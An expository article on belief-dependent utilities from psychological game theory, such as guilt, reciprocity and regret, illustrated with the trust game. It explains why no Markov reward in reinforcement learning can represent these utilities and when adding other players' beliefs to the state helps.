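# Why rewards that depend on other players' beliefs are hard for reinforcement learning

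## What is a belief-dependent utility?

In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards as it acts and learns to make their total as large as possible. Designers usually compute these rewards from what has happened, for example by giving a point for a captured piece or a penalty for a collision. Some human motives also depend on what other people believe. Someone who keeps money that a friend was counting on may feel guilty, but may feel nothing after keeping the same sum from a friend who never expected it back.

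A utility is a number that measures how much a player values the way a game turned out. Economists call a utility belief-dependent if it can differ between two plays of the game with identical actions and outcomes because the players' beliefs differ. Psychological game theory, the branch of economics that studies these utilities, dates from the late 1980s.

### Rewards in reinforcement learning

In the basic reinforcement learning model, an agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, which contains everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. The agent chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a), which in some versions also depends on the new state. A policy, which game theorists call a strategy, is the agent's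 rule for choosing actions.

The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. The designer fixes the function r before learning starts, and it stays the same whatever policy the agent learns. A reward that is a fixed function of the current state and action is called a Markov reward. Earlier events can affect it only if the state records them.

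A Markov game extends the model to several agents. The current state s and the joint action a (the list of what every agent does at that step) determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent i has its own reward function rᵢ(s, a). These rewards can express many social motives. For example, an agent can lose reward whenever another agent ends up poorer, or gain reward whenever another agent gains. Such rewards are called outcome-based because the designer can compute them from what the agents received. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020), a survey of the field, lists altruism and aversion to inequality among the motives that traditional game theory can handle. However, rᵢ(s, a) cannot depend directly on what the other agents think.

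### The trust game

The standard example is a two-player game with at most two moves, which *Dynamic psychological games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2009) uses to introduce most of its ideas. Ann moves first. She can opt out, in which case she and Bob get 1 dollar each, or trust Bob. If she trusts him, Bob can share, which gives them 2 dollars each, or grab, which gives Ann nothing and Bob 4 dollars. Economists call these dollar amounts material payoffs, to distinguish them from what the players ultimately care about.

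If both players care only about money, Bob would grab, since 4 is more than 2. Ann expects this and opts out, since 1 is more than 0. They end with 1 each, although both could have had 2. The game is easy to write as a Markov game, with one state in which Ann moves, one in which Bob moves, and a reward of 4 to Bob for the action "grab" in his state.

Now suppose that Bob dislikes letting Ann down. How much he lets her down depends on what she expected. Let α (alpha) be the probability Ann assigns at the start to Bob sharing if she trusts him. Battigalli and Dufwenberg set Bob's payoff from grabbing to 4 − 5α and leave every other payoff unchanged.

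| Ending | Ann's money | Bob's money | Bob's utility with guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann opts out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ann trusts, Bob shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ann trusts, Bob grabs | 0 | 4 | 4 − 5α |

If Ann was sure that Bob would grab (α = 0), grabbing is worth 4 to him. If she thought he was equally likely to grab or share, it is worth 1.5. If she was certain that he would share, it is worth −1, which is less than he would have got if she had never trusted him. In all three cases Ann trusted, Bob grabbed, and the monetary payoffs were the same. A Markov reward assigns a single number to "grab" in Bob's state, and the next section proves that no number works.

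Bob cannot observe α because it is in Ann's head, so he has to estimate it. Let β (beta) be his estimate after he has seen Ann trust him. Grabbing then gives him an expected utility of 4 − 5β, while sharing gives him 2 for certain. The two are equal at β = 0.4, so Bob prefers to share when β is higher and to grab when it is lower.

### Beliefs about actions and beliefs about beliefs

Ann's α is a first-order belief, meaning a player's probabilities for what the others will do. A second-order belief is a belief about another player's first-order belief. Bob's is a probability distribution over the possible values of α, and β is its mean. Bob needs only the mean to calculate his expected utility here, because 4 − 5α is linear in α.

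Ann may also have a belief about β, which is a third-order belief, Bob may have a belief about that, and so on. In the general theory, the domain of the utility functions includes infinite hierarchies of beliefs, as *Language-based Games* (2013) explains in its introduction. Most applications need only the first two orders. Some machine-learning papers start numbering at zero and call α a zero-order belief, which can confuse readers who move between fields.

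Bob's utility could contain β, which he knows, instead of α, which he does not. Battigalli and Dufwenberg show that Bob acts the same way with either. If his utility from grabbing is 4 − 5α, its expected value to him is 4 − 5β, so he compares the same two numbers in both cases. They see two advantages in using α. It requires one fewer layer of belief, and it separates what Bob cares about (how disappointed Ann is) from how he predicts it (his estimate of her expectations). This separation matters when agents learn, because an agent can have the right motive but a poor estimate.

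### The guilt formula

The 5 in 4 − 5α is an arbitrary number in the example, but it also follows from a general formula for guilt. In words:

Bob's utility = Bob's money − θ × max{0, the money Ann expected − the money Ann got}

The bracketed difference is Ann's disappointment. It counts only when positive, so Bob gains nothing by exceeding her expectations. θ (theta) is Bob's sensitivity to guilt. *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019) interprets it as the amount of money Bob would give up to reduce Ann's disappointment by one dollar.

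If Ann plans to trust Bob, she expects 2 dollars with probability α and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2α. If Bob grabs, she gets 0, so her disappointment is 2α and his utility is 4 − 2θα, or 4 − 5α when θ = 5/2. If Bob shares, Ann gets 2, which is at least as much as she expected, so he feels no guilt and his utility is just his 2 dollars. Bob is therefore willing to share if 2 ≥ 4 − 2θβ, that is, if θβ is at least 1. With θ = 5/2, this again gives a threshold of 0.4 for β. If θ is below 1, Bob grabs regardless of what he thinks Ann expects, because β cannot exceed 1.

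The same formula also applies when only one player acts. In the 2020 survey, Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe a traveller who tips a taxi driver exactly what she believes he expects. The driver makes no choice, and the two will never meet again. The traveller's utility is the money left in her wallet minus θ times the amount by which her tip falls short of what the driver expected. If θ is above 1, each dollar she withholds from the expected tip lowers her utility through guilt by more than the extra dollar raises it. She therefore tips what she thinks he expects, and a traveller with the same tastes but a different belief about the driver's expectation tips a different amount.

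This kind of guilt can also explain why talk matters. Suppose Bob promises to share before Ann decides. The promise doesn't change any of the monetary payoffs. But if Ann believes him, α goes up, and if Bob knows that she believes him, β goes up too, which gives him a reason to keep his word. The survey credits this account of promises to Charness and Dufwenberg (2006). Bob may never feel any guilt, because he shares in order to avoid it.

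Under the formula, any expectation can trigger guilt, even an unreasonable one. If the driver expected everything in the traveller's wallet, she would feel very guilty about giving him less, though in life she might well find him obnoxious and enjoy giving him nothing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg acknowledge this weakness, but kept the model that way for simplicity. Researchers have used the formula nearly unchanged in learning agents, as in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

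### Other motives that depend on beliefs

Reciprocity is the wish to be kind to those who are kind and unkind to those who are not. It depends on beliefs because whether Ann was being kind when she trusted Bob depends on what she thought he would do with the money. One common measure of kindness takes the payoff that Ann believes she is giving Bob and subtracts the average of the most and the least that she believes she could have given him. In the trust game, Ann believes that trusting gives Bob 4 − 2α and opting out gives him 1, so the kindness of trusting is 1.5 − α. The more confident Ann is that Bob will share, the less generous her trust looks. A higher α therefore makes a guilt-averse Bob more inclined to share and a reciprocating Bob less inclined, so a designer who wants an agent to "care about expectations" has to choose between guilt aversion and reciprocity.

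The strength of the motive can change the outcome. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) reports computed equilibria for an ultimatum game in which one player proposes a greedy or a fair division of 10 units and the other accepts or rejects it. When neither player cares about reciprocity, a greedy proposal followed by acceptance is an equilibrium. When both players' sensitivity to reciprocity is set to 1, the computed equilibrium is a fair proposal that is accepted, giving each player 5 units.

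Disappointment, like guilt, depends on the difference between expected and actual payoff, but the payoff is the player's own money. The payoff she expected depends partly on what she planned to do, so her utility depends on her own plan. Game theorists call this own-plan dependence.

Regret compares what a player got with what he believes he would have got had he chosen differently. *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a man who must accept or reject a job offer without knowing whether a better one is available elsewhere. If he is averse enough to regret, he rejects the offer when he would find out afterwards, but accepts it when he would never find out. In traditional game theory, what players learn after the last move cannot affect what they do.

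People also care about what others think of them. The 2020 survey describes an experiment in which a subject rolls a die in private and receives the number he reports in money, except that a six pays nothing. In one model, by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018), the subject's utility is the money minus a sensitivity parameter times the amount by which an onlooker thinks he has overstated the roll. If that parameter is above 2, neither complete honesty nor always claiming a five is an equilibrium, and the model predicts partial lies. If the onlooker could see the die, partial lies would disappear, because the subject would report honestly if the parameter were above 1 and claim a five if it were below.

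Finally, people follow norms because others expect them to. Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they have two kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are beliefs that enough other people follow the rule. Normative expectations are beliefs that enough other people think one ought to follow it, and may be ready to punish those who don't. Someone who loses either expectation may stop complying even if her tastes haven't changed. In the guilt formula, "expect" means only "predict", but in the normative case it means thinking that someone ought to do something. Ann might have heard bad things about Bob and be sure that he will grab, while still thinking that he ought to share. Her α is then zero and Bob has no guilt to avoid, but a norm of sharing could still lead him to share if he believes that most people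 in his position do and that others think he should.

### Where the theory comes from

In traditional game theory, a player's utility u(z) depends only on the complete play z, which lists every action that anyone took. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989), the founding paper of psychological game theory, let utility also depend on the player's own hierarchy of beliefs before the game began (about the others' strategies, about their beliefs, and so on). *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* (Geanakoplos, 1996) later applied this idea to Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. It argues that the man in the paradox is worse off for having an extra and apparently superior option, because the option changes what God expects him to do.

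Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009) found the original framework too narrow for many of the motives it was meant to describe, a limitation already acknowledged in the original paper, and relaxed it in several ways. The trust game illustrates most of these changes.

Utilities can also depend on beliefs that players update during the game. Bob's β is his estimate of α after seeing Ann trust him, so a theory limited to beliefs held before the game can't include it. Updating can change the outcome. Trusting is worth 2α to Ann and opting out is worth 1, so a rational Ann trusts only if α is at least 1/2. Whatever Bob thought of Ann's expectations beforehand, once she trusts him he can infer that α is at least 1/2. His β is then also at least 1/2, which makes grabbing worth at most 1.5 to him, so he shares and gets 2. Ann can work this out too, so she trusts him confidently and also gets 2. The argument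 assumes a lot of reasoning on both sides, and if Bob thought Ann had trusted him by mistake, he would have no reason to raise his estimate.

They also let a player's utility depend directly on other players' beliefs, as in 4 − 5α. This is convenient, and they argue that it is sometimes the right description of a motive. In their example, an unemployed woman wants the respect of a neighbour whose taxes pay for her benefits, so she cares about the neighbour's opinion of how able she is and how hard she has tried. *Language-based Games* has a simpler example, in which Bob wants his marriage proposal to surprise Alice. Alice has no move to make, but Bob's utility has to include her beliefs about what he will do.

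Utility can also depend on other players' plans. Battigalli and Dufwenberg vary the trust game so that Ann, after Bob has shared, can either keep her gain or throw it away. If she planned to keep it, she expected 2α, and Bob lets her down by grabbing. If she planned to throw it away, she expected nothing from trusting him, so he can grab without guilt and get a utility of 4. Ann's belief about Bob and the events of the game are the same in both cases, because Bob grabs before she can carry out either plan.

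With these additions, a player's utility takes the form u(z, μ, s₋ᵢ), where μ contains all players' updated belief hierarchies and s₋ᵢ contains the other players' strategies. Battigalli and Dufwenberg also dropped the requirement that players' beliefs be in equilibrium, because they thought coordinating on an equilibrium was unlikely to be easier in a psychological game than in an ordinary one. Later work has mostly used simpler utilities. In their 2019 framework, Battigalli and colleagues concentrate on utilities that depend on first-order beliefs, both the player's own and those of others, which they consider enough for most applications.

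### How this differs from incomplete information

Game theory already had a model for players who are unsure about things that affect their payoffs, called a game of incomplete information. In such a game, some fact, such as a worker's ability or the amount of oil under a field, is fixed before play begins, and at least one player does not know it. Players have beliefs about the fact and about each other's beliefs, and their expected payoffs depend on those beliefs. Psychological games are different, although they look similar.

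In the trust game, suppose instead that Bob feels no guilt about disappointing Ann's expectations but hates taking money from the poor. Grabbing is worth 4 to him if Ann is rich and −1 if she is poor. He does not know which she is, but believes she is poor with probability q. By the same arithmetic as for guilt, the expected value of grabbing is 4(1 − q) − q, or 4 − 5q, so he shares if q is above 0.4.

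The difference lies in what the probability is about. Whether Ann is poor was settled before the game, and Bob's policy can't change it. A modeller can write down the payoff for each ending and each possible state of Ann's finances, and those numbers hold however the two of them play. But α is Ann's probability for Bob's own action. If she knows him well, α is near 0 when he always grabs and near 1 when he nearly always shares. Grabbing is therefore worth close to 4 to a Bob who always does it, and close to −1 to a Bob who nearly always shares but grabs this once. Battigalli and Dufwenberg call the payoffs at the end of a psychological game endogenous, because the modeller has to work out the beliefs by analysing how the game is played before knowing what the endings are worth. In a game of incomplete information the payoffs are exogenous, given from outside along with the unknown fact and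 the players' beliefs about it.

The two can occur in one game. Ann may not know Bob's θ, a fixed fact about him, while Bob cares about her α, which is not fixed. Concern for reputation combines them more closely. In the economist Douglas Bernheim's model of conformity (1994), which the 2020 survey recasts as a psychological game, people have fixed tastes in clothing and care what others infer about those tastes from what they wear. The belief they care about concerns a fixed fact, but observers form it by working out what sort of person would wear a given colour, which depends on what everyone else has chosen to wear.

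## Why can no reward on states and actions express such a utility?

Two plays of the trust game that differ only in Ann's belief show that no Markov reward can represent Bob's aversion to guilt.

### Two plays with the same events

Suppose Bob guesses Ann's expectation correctly in two plays of the game, so β equals α in each. In one play α is 0.2, and in the other it is 0.8. Ann trusts him both times, and he chooses between sharing, which is worth 2 to him, and grabbing, which is worth 4 − 5α.

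| α | Value of sharing | Value of grabbing | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | Grab |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0 | Share |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. When Bob moves, the state is the same in both plays: Ann has trusted him, and the same money is at stake.
2. A Markov reward gives one number for sharing in that state, r(s, share), and one for grabbing, r(s, grab).
3. The game ends after Bob's move, so an agent that maximises its return picks the action with the larger number.
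4. To match Bob's choice when α is 0.2, r(s, grab) must be larger than r(s, share).
5. To match his choice when α is 0.8, r(s, share) must be larger than r(s, grab).

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so no Markov reward gives the right choice in both plays.

The usual extensions of the reward function don't help. A reward that depends on the next state fails because grabbing leads to the same next state in both plays. A random reward fails because the agent maximises its average, which is again one number for both plays. Even a reward that depends on the entire history fails, since the history is "Ann trusted, Bob grabbed" in both. Markov rewards fail for some goals only because those goals require memory, but remembering more events would not help Bob.

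If Ann cares only about money, she trusts Bob only when α is at least 0.5, so the play with α = 0.2 never happens. Whether a reward on states and actions can then reproduce Bob's choices depends on how strong his guilt is. If his sensitivity θ is 2.5, he shares whenever she trusts him, and a reward of 2 for sharing and 1 for grabbing reproduces his choices. If θ is 1.25, grabbing is worth 4 − 2.5α, while sharing is still worth 2. He grabs at α = 0.6, where grabbing is worth 2.5, and shares at α = 0.9, where it is worth 1.75. Ann would trust him at either level, so both choices can occur.

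A reward on states and actions can still produce the right behavior in some cases. If α never varied, the designer could work out 4 − 5α once and use it as the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. A designer who already knows that Bob ought to share can therefore always reward him for sharing. But such a reward encodes the designer's conclusion about one situation, and it may favor the wrong action when Ann's expectations change.

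Three features of beliefs cause the failure. They are easy to confuse because the trust game contains all three, but they need different remedies.

### A variable is missing from the state

The problem is partly that the state omits α, which affects Bob's utility. The same five steps apply to an ordinary variable such as Ann's wealth, if Bob hates taking money from the poor and the state omits it. Reinforcement learning can still represent his concern for the poor, because the designer can add Ann's wealth to the state.

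Risk aversion is a less obvious case. As Skalse and Abate point out, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already won, and the standard state need not include this running total. If the designer adds it, each reward can be the change in the utility of the total. Without discounting, these changes add up to the utility of the final total.

α is a probability for Bob's own behaviour, and the events of the game may never reveal it. Adding α to the state would therefore not solve the problem the way adding wealth or winnings would.

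### The belief is about the agent's own policy

Let p be the probability that Bob shares if Ann trusts him. Suppose that Ann knows him well, so that her belief is correct and α equals p. Once she has trusted him, his expected utility is

U(p) = 2p + (1 − p)(4 − 5p) = 4 − 7p + 5p²

Without guilt, Bob's expected utility would be 2p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − 2p. This is a straight line, so each extra percentage point of sharing lowers his utility by the same amount. Any fixed pair of rewards for the two actions produces a straight line. With guilt, the squared term appears because p enters twice, as the frequency with which Bob shares and as the belief that determines how bad it is to grab.

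If Ann's belief stayed fixed at some α while Bob varied p, his expected utility would be 2p + (1 − p)(4 − 5α), which is again linear in p. The definition of psychological equilibrium uses this calculation, holding beliefs fixed while checking whether a player would gain by deviating. The check is therefore an ordinary decision problem, but its payoffs depend on the policy being checked.

*Expectation vs. Reality* gives an example, originally from Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, where one action has three different values for this reason. A proposer submits a proposal, which goes to one of two reviewers with equal probability. One reviewer always prefers to reject, while the other likes to accept when the proposer is confident. If the proposal reaches the second reviewer, rejecting is worth 1 to him, and accepting is worth 6 times the probability he thinks the proposer assigns to acceptance.

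Suppose this reviewer accepts with probability p and everyone's beliefs are correct. The proposer then puts the chance of acceptance at p/2, so accepting is worth 3p to the reviewer. If he never accepts, accepting is worth 0 and he does better to reject. If he always accepts, accepting is worth 3 and he does better to accept. If he accepts one time in three, accepting is worth 1, the same as rejecting. All three policies are therefore equilibria. To write down the reward for "accept", a designer would have to know in advance which policy the agent would follow.

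Dependence on the policy can also make randomising valuable in itself. In another game from *Expectation vs. Reality*, player 2 chooses between actions a and b and gets 0 either way. Player 1 has no move, but her utility depends on how likely she thinks it is that player 2 will choose a. If her belief is correct and p is the probability of a, her expected utility is

u(p) = −(400/81)p² + (40/9)p

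If player 2 chooses b for certain, p is 0 and so is her utility. If he chooses a for certain, she gets −400/81 + 360/81 = −40/81, or about −0.49. Her utility peaks at p = 0.45, where the slope of the curve, 40/9 − (800/81)p, is zero and she gets −1 + 2 = 1. One can picture her as someone who enjoys suspense. Averaging the values of the two certain choices would give 0.45 × (−0.49) + 0.55 × 0, or about −0.22. The rest of her utility comes from the odds themselves.

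Suppose player 2 is a learning agent and the designer wants him to act for player 1's benefit. A Markov reward gives him r(a) for one action and r(b) for the other, so his expected reward is p·r(a) + (1 − p)·r(b). His best policy is p = 1 if r(a) is larger and p = 0 if r(b) is larger. The designer can make p = 0.45 optimal only by setting the two rewards equal, but then every value of p is optimal, including p = 1, which is the worst policy for player 1.

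An ordinary decision problem with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it takes a single action in each state. Randomising between equally good actions doesn't change the expected reward. So when only one player in an ordinary game has a choice, a program looking for the best equilibrium need only consider that player's deterministic options. In a psychological game, it may have to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem instead. *Expectation vs. Reality* describes an extension of PRISM-games, a program for analysing games, that solves such problems. Its rewards are formulas containing the unknown action probabilities, so the program can't evaluate them in advance.

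In the example, p = 0.45 is the best policy for the players together, but a self-interested Player 2 has no particular reason to choose it. He has no stake in the result, so every p is an equilibrium. A curved utility also doesn't always favour randomising. Bob's utility of 4 − 7p + 5p² is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 1.55, and rises towards both ends, reaching 4 if he always grabs (p = 0) and 2 if he always shares (p = 1).

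### Beliefs about moves that nobody makes

In Battigalli and Dufwenberg's framework, a first-order belief covers the other players' complete strategies, including what they would do at points that play never reaches. Players also hold beliefs throughout the game, including while someone else is moving and after the last move. Even a detailed record of the game contains only what the players did.

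Suppose Ann opts out and takes her 1 dollar, so Bob never moves. If Ann is prone to regret, Battigalli and Dufwenberg's formula subtracts what she got from the most she could have expected from any choice, given what she believes at the end. It multiplies the difference by her sensitivity to regret and deducts the result from her money. Trusting Bob would have brought her 2α dollars on average. If her belief α is 0.3, that is less than a dollar and she regrets nothing. If α is 0.8, she could have expected 1.6 dollars, so she loses 0.6 times her sensitivity. The complete record is "Ann opted out" in both cases, but her utility differs because of her belief about a move Bob never had the chance to make.

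Battigalli and Dufwenberg note that two beliefs can agree on the probability of every outcome and still produce different utilities. Suppose Ann can trust Bob with a small sum or a large one, but not both. She might think he is equally likely to be honest and share whichever sum she gives him, or to be a thief and keep it. Or she might think he would toss a coin to decide, whichever sum she gave him. Under either belief, he has an even chance of sharing. But Bob might mind her suspecting that he is a thief more than her thinking that he is capricious.

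Shame depends on a belief that someone forms after the last move. In *The Power of Shame and the Rationality of Trust* (2008), the economist Steven Tadelis proposes shame as an explanation for unselfish behaviour in experiments. Shame comes from what other people believe, whereas he describes altruism, a taste for fairness, reciprocity and concern for one's self-image as coming from within. An experimenter can isolate the effect of shame by changing only what the first player learns afterwards about the second player's choice. The actions and payments stay the same, so a second player who cares only about who gets what has no reason to act differently. Tadelis found that this change affected behaviour, and his experiments indicated that first players anticipated the effect of shame when they decided whether to trust.

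A designer could reproduce this difference by adding to the state whether the first player will find out, since the experimenter decides that before anyone moves. This is harder when Ann has to infer what Bob did. Suppose Ann sees only her own money, and bad luck leaves her with nothing one time in six when Bob shares. If she gets nothing, she believes Bob grabbed with probability (1 − α)/((1 − α) + α/6), which is 0.96 if α was 0.2 and 0.6 if α was 0.8. If Bob cares about her opinion of him, he would therefore feel more ashamed when she had thought him less likely to share, even though his action and what she saw were the same.

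### General results on Markov rewards

The reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Several researchers have asked which goals a Markov reward can express. The results below concern a single agent, so they don't directly prove anything about other players' beliefs. But some of the goals that no Markov reward can express are similar in structure to belief-dependent utilities.

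Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They proved that, under each definition, there are environments with tasks that no Markov reward captures. One counterexample has two states and two actions, a₁ and a₂. A policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state, so there are two acceptable policies. If both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so a policy that takes a₁ everywhere is also optimal, even though it is not acceptable. The same problem arises when a robot on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

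In these tasks, whether an action is acceptable depends on what the policy does elsewhere. A belief about a policy creates a similar dependence, because the value of grabbing on one occasion depends on how often Bob would grab.

Another of their counterexamples is closer to beliefs about moves that nobody makes. The designer wants the agent to take a₂ in the left state and a₁ in the right state, which the agent never reaches, so no reward can rank this policy above one that takes a₂ in both. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, find this kind of example unsatisfying because achieving the goal would require the agent to experience outcomes that can't occur. Their objection is reasonable for an agent on its own, but it has less force when other people are involved, since Bob can care about what Ann thinks he would have done even if she never trusts him.

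Abel and colleagues also proved that, for some tasks, each of several environments has a reward that expresses the task, but no single reward expresses it in all of them. The trust game is similar, because one reward works for α = 0.2 and another for α = 0.8, but none works for both. The parallel isn't exact, because the environments in their proof differ in how actions lead to new states, whereas the two plays of the trust game differ only in what Ann believes.

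To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly for environments with four states and three actions. They used an algorithm to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward. This suggests that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived exceptions, although random sets of policies may not resemble designers' actual goals.

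Skalse and Abate mainly treated a task as a ranking of all policies. Learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy in a complex environment, so a reward needs to rank imperfect policies correctly as well. They obtained results for three kinds of task:

- If an agent has several rewards to balance, a single Markov reward can replace them only if the balance amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes, for example, maximising whichever reward is lowest, except in special cases.
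- If the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank all trajectories in the same way must have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. The standard risk-averse utilities are curved functions of the return, so no Markov reward can reproduce them.
- Modal tasks depend on what could happen as well as on what does. An example is the instruction always to be able to return to the starting state. In any one environment some Markov reward expresses such a task, but no single reward expresses it in every environment, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference.

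Modal tasks resemble beliefs about moves that nobody makes, because both concern things that may never happen. But the environment's transition probabilities determine whether the agent could return to the start, so a program with a model of the environment can compute it, whereas those probabilities don't determine what Ann thinks Bob would do.

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They described a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, where a history lists the agent's observations and actions. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The ranking must compare any two distributions (completeness) and contain no cycles (transitivity). If the agent prefers distribution A to distribution B, it must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble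 between B and C at the same odds (independence). And if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B (continuity).

A ranking that meets these four conditions has a utility function over histories, and the designer can set the reward for each step equal to the change in utility. But that reward may depend on the whole history. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. In the undiscounted case, an agent facing two equally likely histories must not care which one has an extra step at the beginning. Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if a Markov reward expresses it, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step.

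Guilt causes a problem before any of the conditions apply. If the history omits Ann's belief, Bob has no single ranking of "trusted and shared" and "trusted and grabbed", because his ranking changes from one play to another. Adding her belief to his observations would fix this, but his utility would still depend on his own policy, which can violate independence. In the suspense example, b for certain is worth 0 and a for certain is worth −0.49, so b is better. Independence then requires b for certain to be at least as good as any gamble between a and b, but a gamble with a 45% chance of a is worth 1, which violates this requirement.

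A ranking of outcomes can still satisfy independence if the outcomes are described more finely, so that getting a when one was sure of it differs from getting a as a surprise. Writing Bob's utility as 4 − 5α already does this. But the agent can no longer mix these finer outcomes freely. If Ann's beliefs are always correct, no policy can produce the outcome in which Bob grabs after she was certain that he would share, and Bob can't change how often he grabs without also changing the utility he gets from each grab.

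An agent may still be able to learn such goals. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for some of the tasks that Markov rewards can't express. They also suggest that, if the objective is a smooth function of several expected returns, an algorithm could improve it by adjusting the policy directly. In the suspense example, an algorithm that started at p = 0.2 and was given the formula for u(p) would compute a positive slope, and could raise p until it reached 0.45. But getting the formula would require a model of how player 1's utility depends on her beliefs about what the algorithm will do.

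## Does adding the co-player's beliefs to the state solve the problem?

Adding Ann's belief to the state solves the problem if she forms it by a fixed rule that Bob knows, from events he can also see. Bob can then calculate α, and the designer can treat it like any other part of the state. If he can't calculate α, he has to infer it, which takes more computation but usually leaves an ordinary kind of decision problem. The amount of computation rises steeply when Ann is also reasoning about Bob, and no choice of state solves the problem if her belief has to match the policy he is still choosing.

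### Beliefs that Bob can calculate

Suppose Ann and Bob play the trust game many times, and the rules make Ann trust him every time, so that only Bob has a choice. Ann predicts his next choice from a running average of his past ones. If he has shared k times in n rounds, her belief is

α = (k + 1)/(n + 2)

The added 1 and 2 start her at α = 0.5, as if she had already seen him share once and grab once. After three rounds, there are four possibilities:

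| Times Bob has shared | α | Value of grabbing now | Value of sharing now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |

In a single game, no Markov reward could make Bob grab at α = 0.2 and share at α = 0.8. Here the designer can add k and n to the state, so the two values of α belong to different states. The reward for grabbing is 4 − 5(k + 1)/(n + 2), a fixed function of the state. Bob's choice changes the state in a known way, since n always rises by 1 and k rises by 1 if he shares. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can handle this.

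The reward no longer depends separately on Bob's policy, because α depends on his past actions rather than on what he is likely to do. Within a round, his expected utility is again linear in his probability of sharing. His choices still affect α in later rounds, but only as actions ordinarily affect later states.

The state has to contain enough information to predict how the belief will change, and α alone is not enough. Before the first round α is 0.5, and one act of sharing raises it to 0.67. After eight rounds with four shares α is also 0.5, but another share raises it only to 0.55. Adding the number of rounds and the number of shares, k, to the state fixes this, and it creates far fewer states than storing the whole history. After ten rounds k has 11 possible values, while there are 1,024 possible sequences of choices.

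The method fails if Bob is wrong about how Ann forms her belief. She might have started out suspicious because a friend warned her, or she might give more weight to recent rounds. The same k and n would then correspond to a different α.

Researchers in robotics and planning have studied a more general version of this case. *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced the observer-aware Markov decision process, in which an agent's reward depends partly on what a passive observer believes about it. In most of the paper's cases, the observer assumes that the agent is pursuing one of several goals, predicts how an agent with each goal would usually behave, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose she expects a robot heading for the left door to step left 90% of the time, and one heading for the right door to step left 30%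 of the time. If she starts at 50% for each door and sees the robot step left, her probability for the left door rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. A designer who wants the robot to make its goal clear can reward it for bringing her belief closer to the truth.

*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the model to observers who see only part of what happens. The agent sees the full state and everything the observer sees, so it can still compute her belief. If she updates by the same Bayesian rule, the state and her belief about it are enough to make the problem Markov. Her belief about only the thing the reward concerns is generally not enough, just as α was not enough without n.

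One of their rewards concerns the agent's next action, as Bob's guilt does. It is 0 if the observer would have guessed the action and −1 if she would not. If she thinks a left turn is 60% likely, turning left gives the agent 0 and turning right gives it −1. This is still a Markov reward because the observer predicts the agent's actions from a policy the designer specified in advance. She assumes the agent is pursuing an ordinary goal and never considers that it may be choosing its actions to look predictable.

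### Beliefs that Bob has to infer

Bob usually can't calculate α because he doesn't know how Ann forms her expectations or everything she has seen. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent can't see the state directly. After taking action a and reaching state s′, it receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o). The agent keeps a probability distribution b over the possible states and updates it by Bayes' rule:

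b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is the probability of the new state before the observation arrives, multiplying by O adjusts it for the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The distribution b contains everything in the agent's history that is useful for choosing actions, so one can treat b as the state of a new, fully observable problem, called the belief MDP.

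In the trust game, α is part of the hidden state, b is Bob's distribution over its possible values, and β is the mean of that distribution. Suppose the rules again make Ann trust him, so he learns nothing from her trust. He thinks α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. He also knows that she smiles 90% of the time when she is confident (α = 0.8) and 30% of the time when she is not. If she smiles, he assigns a 75% probability to α = 0.8. This raises β to 0.65 and makes grabbing worth 0.75 to him, so he shares. If she doesn't smile, β falls to 0.275 and grabbing is worth about 2.6, so he grabs.

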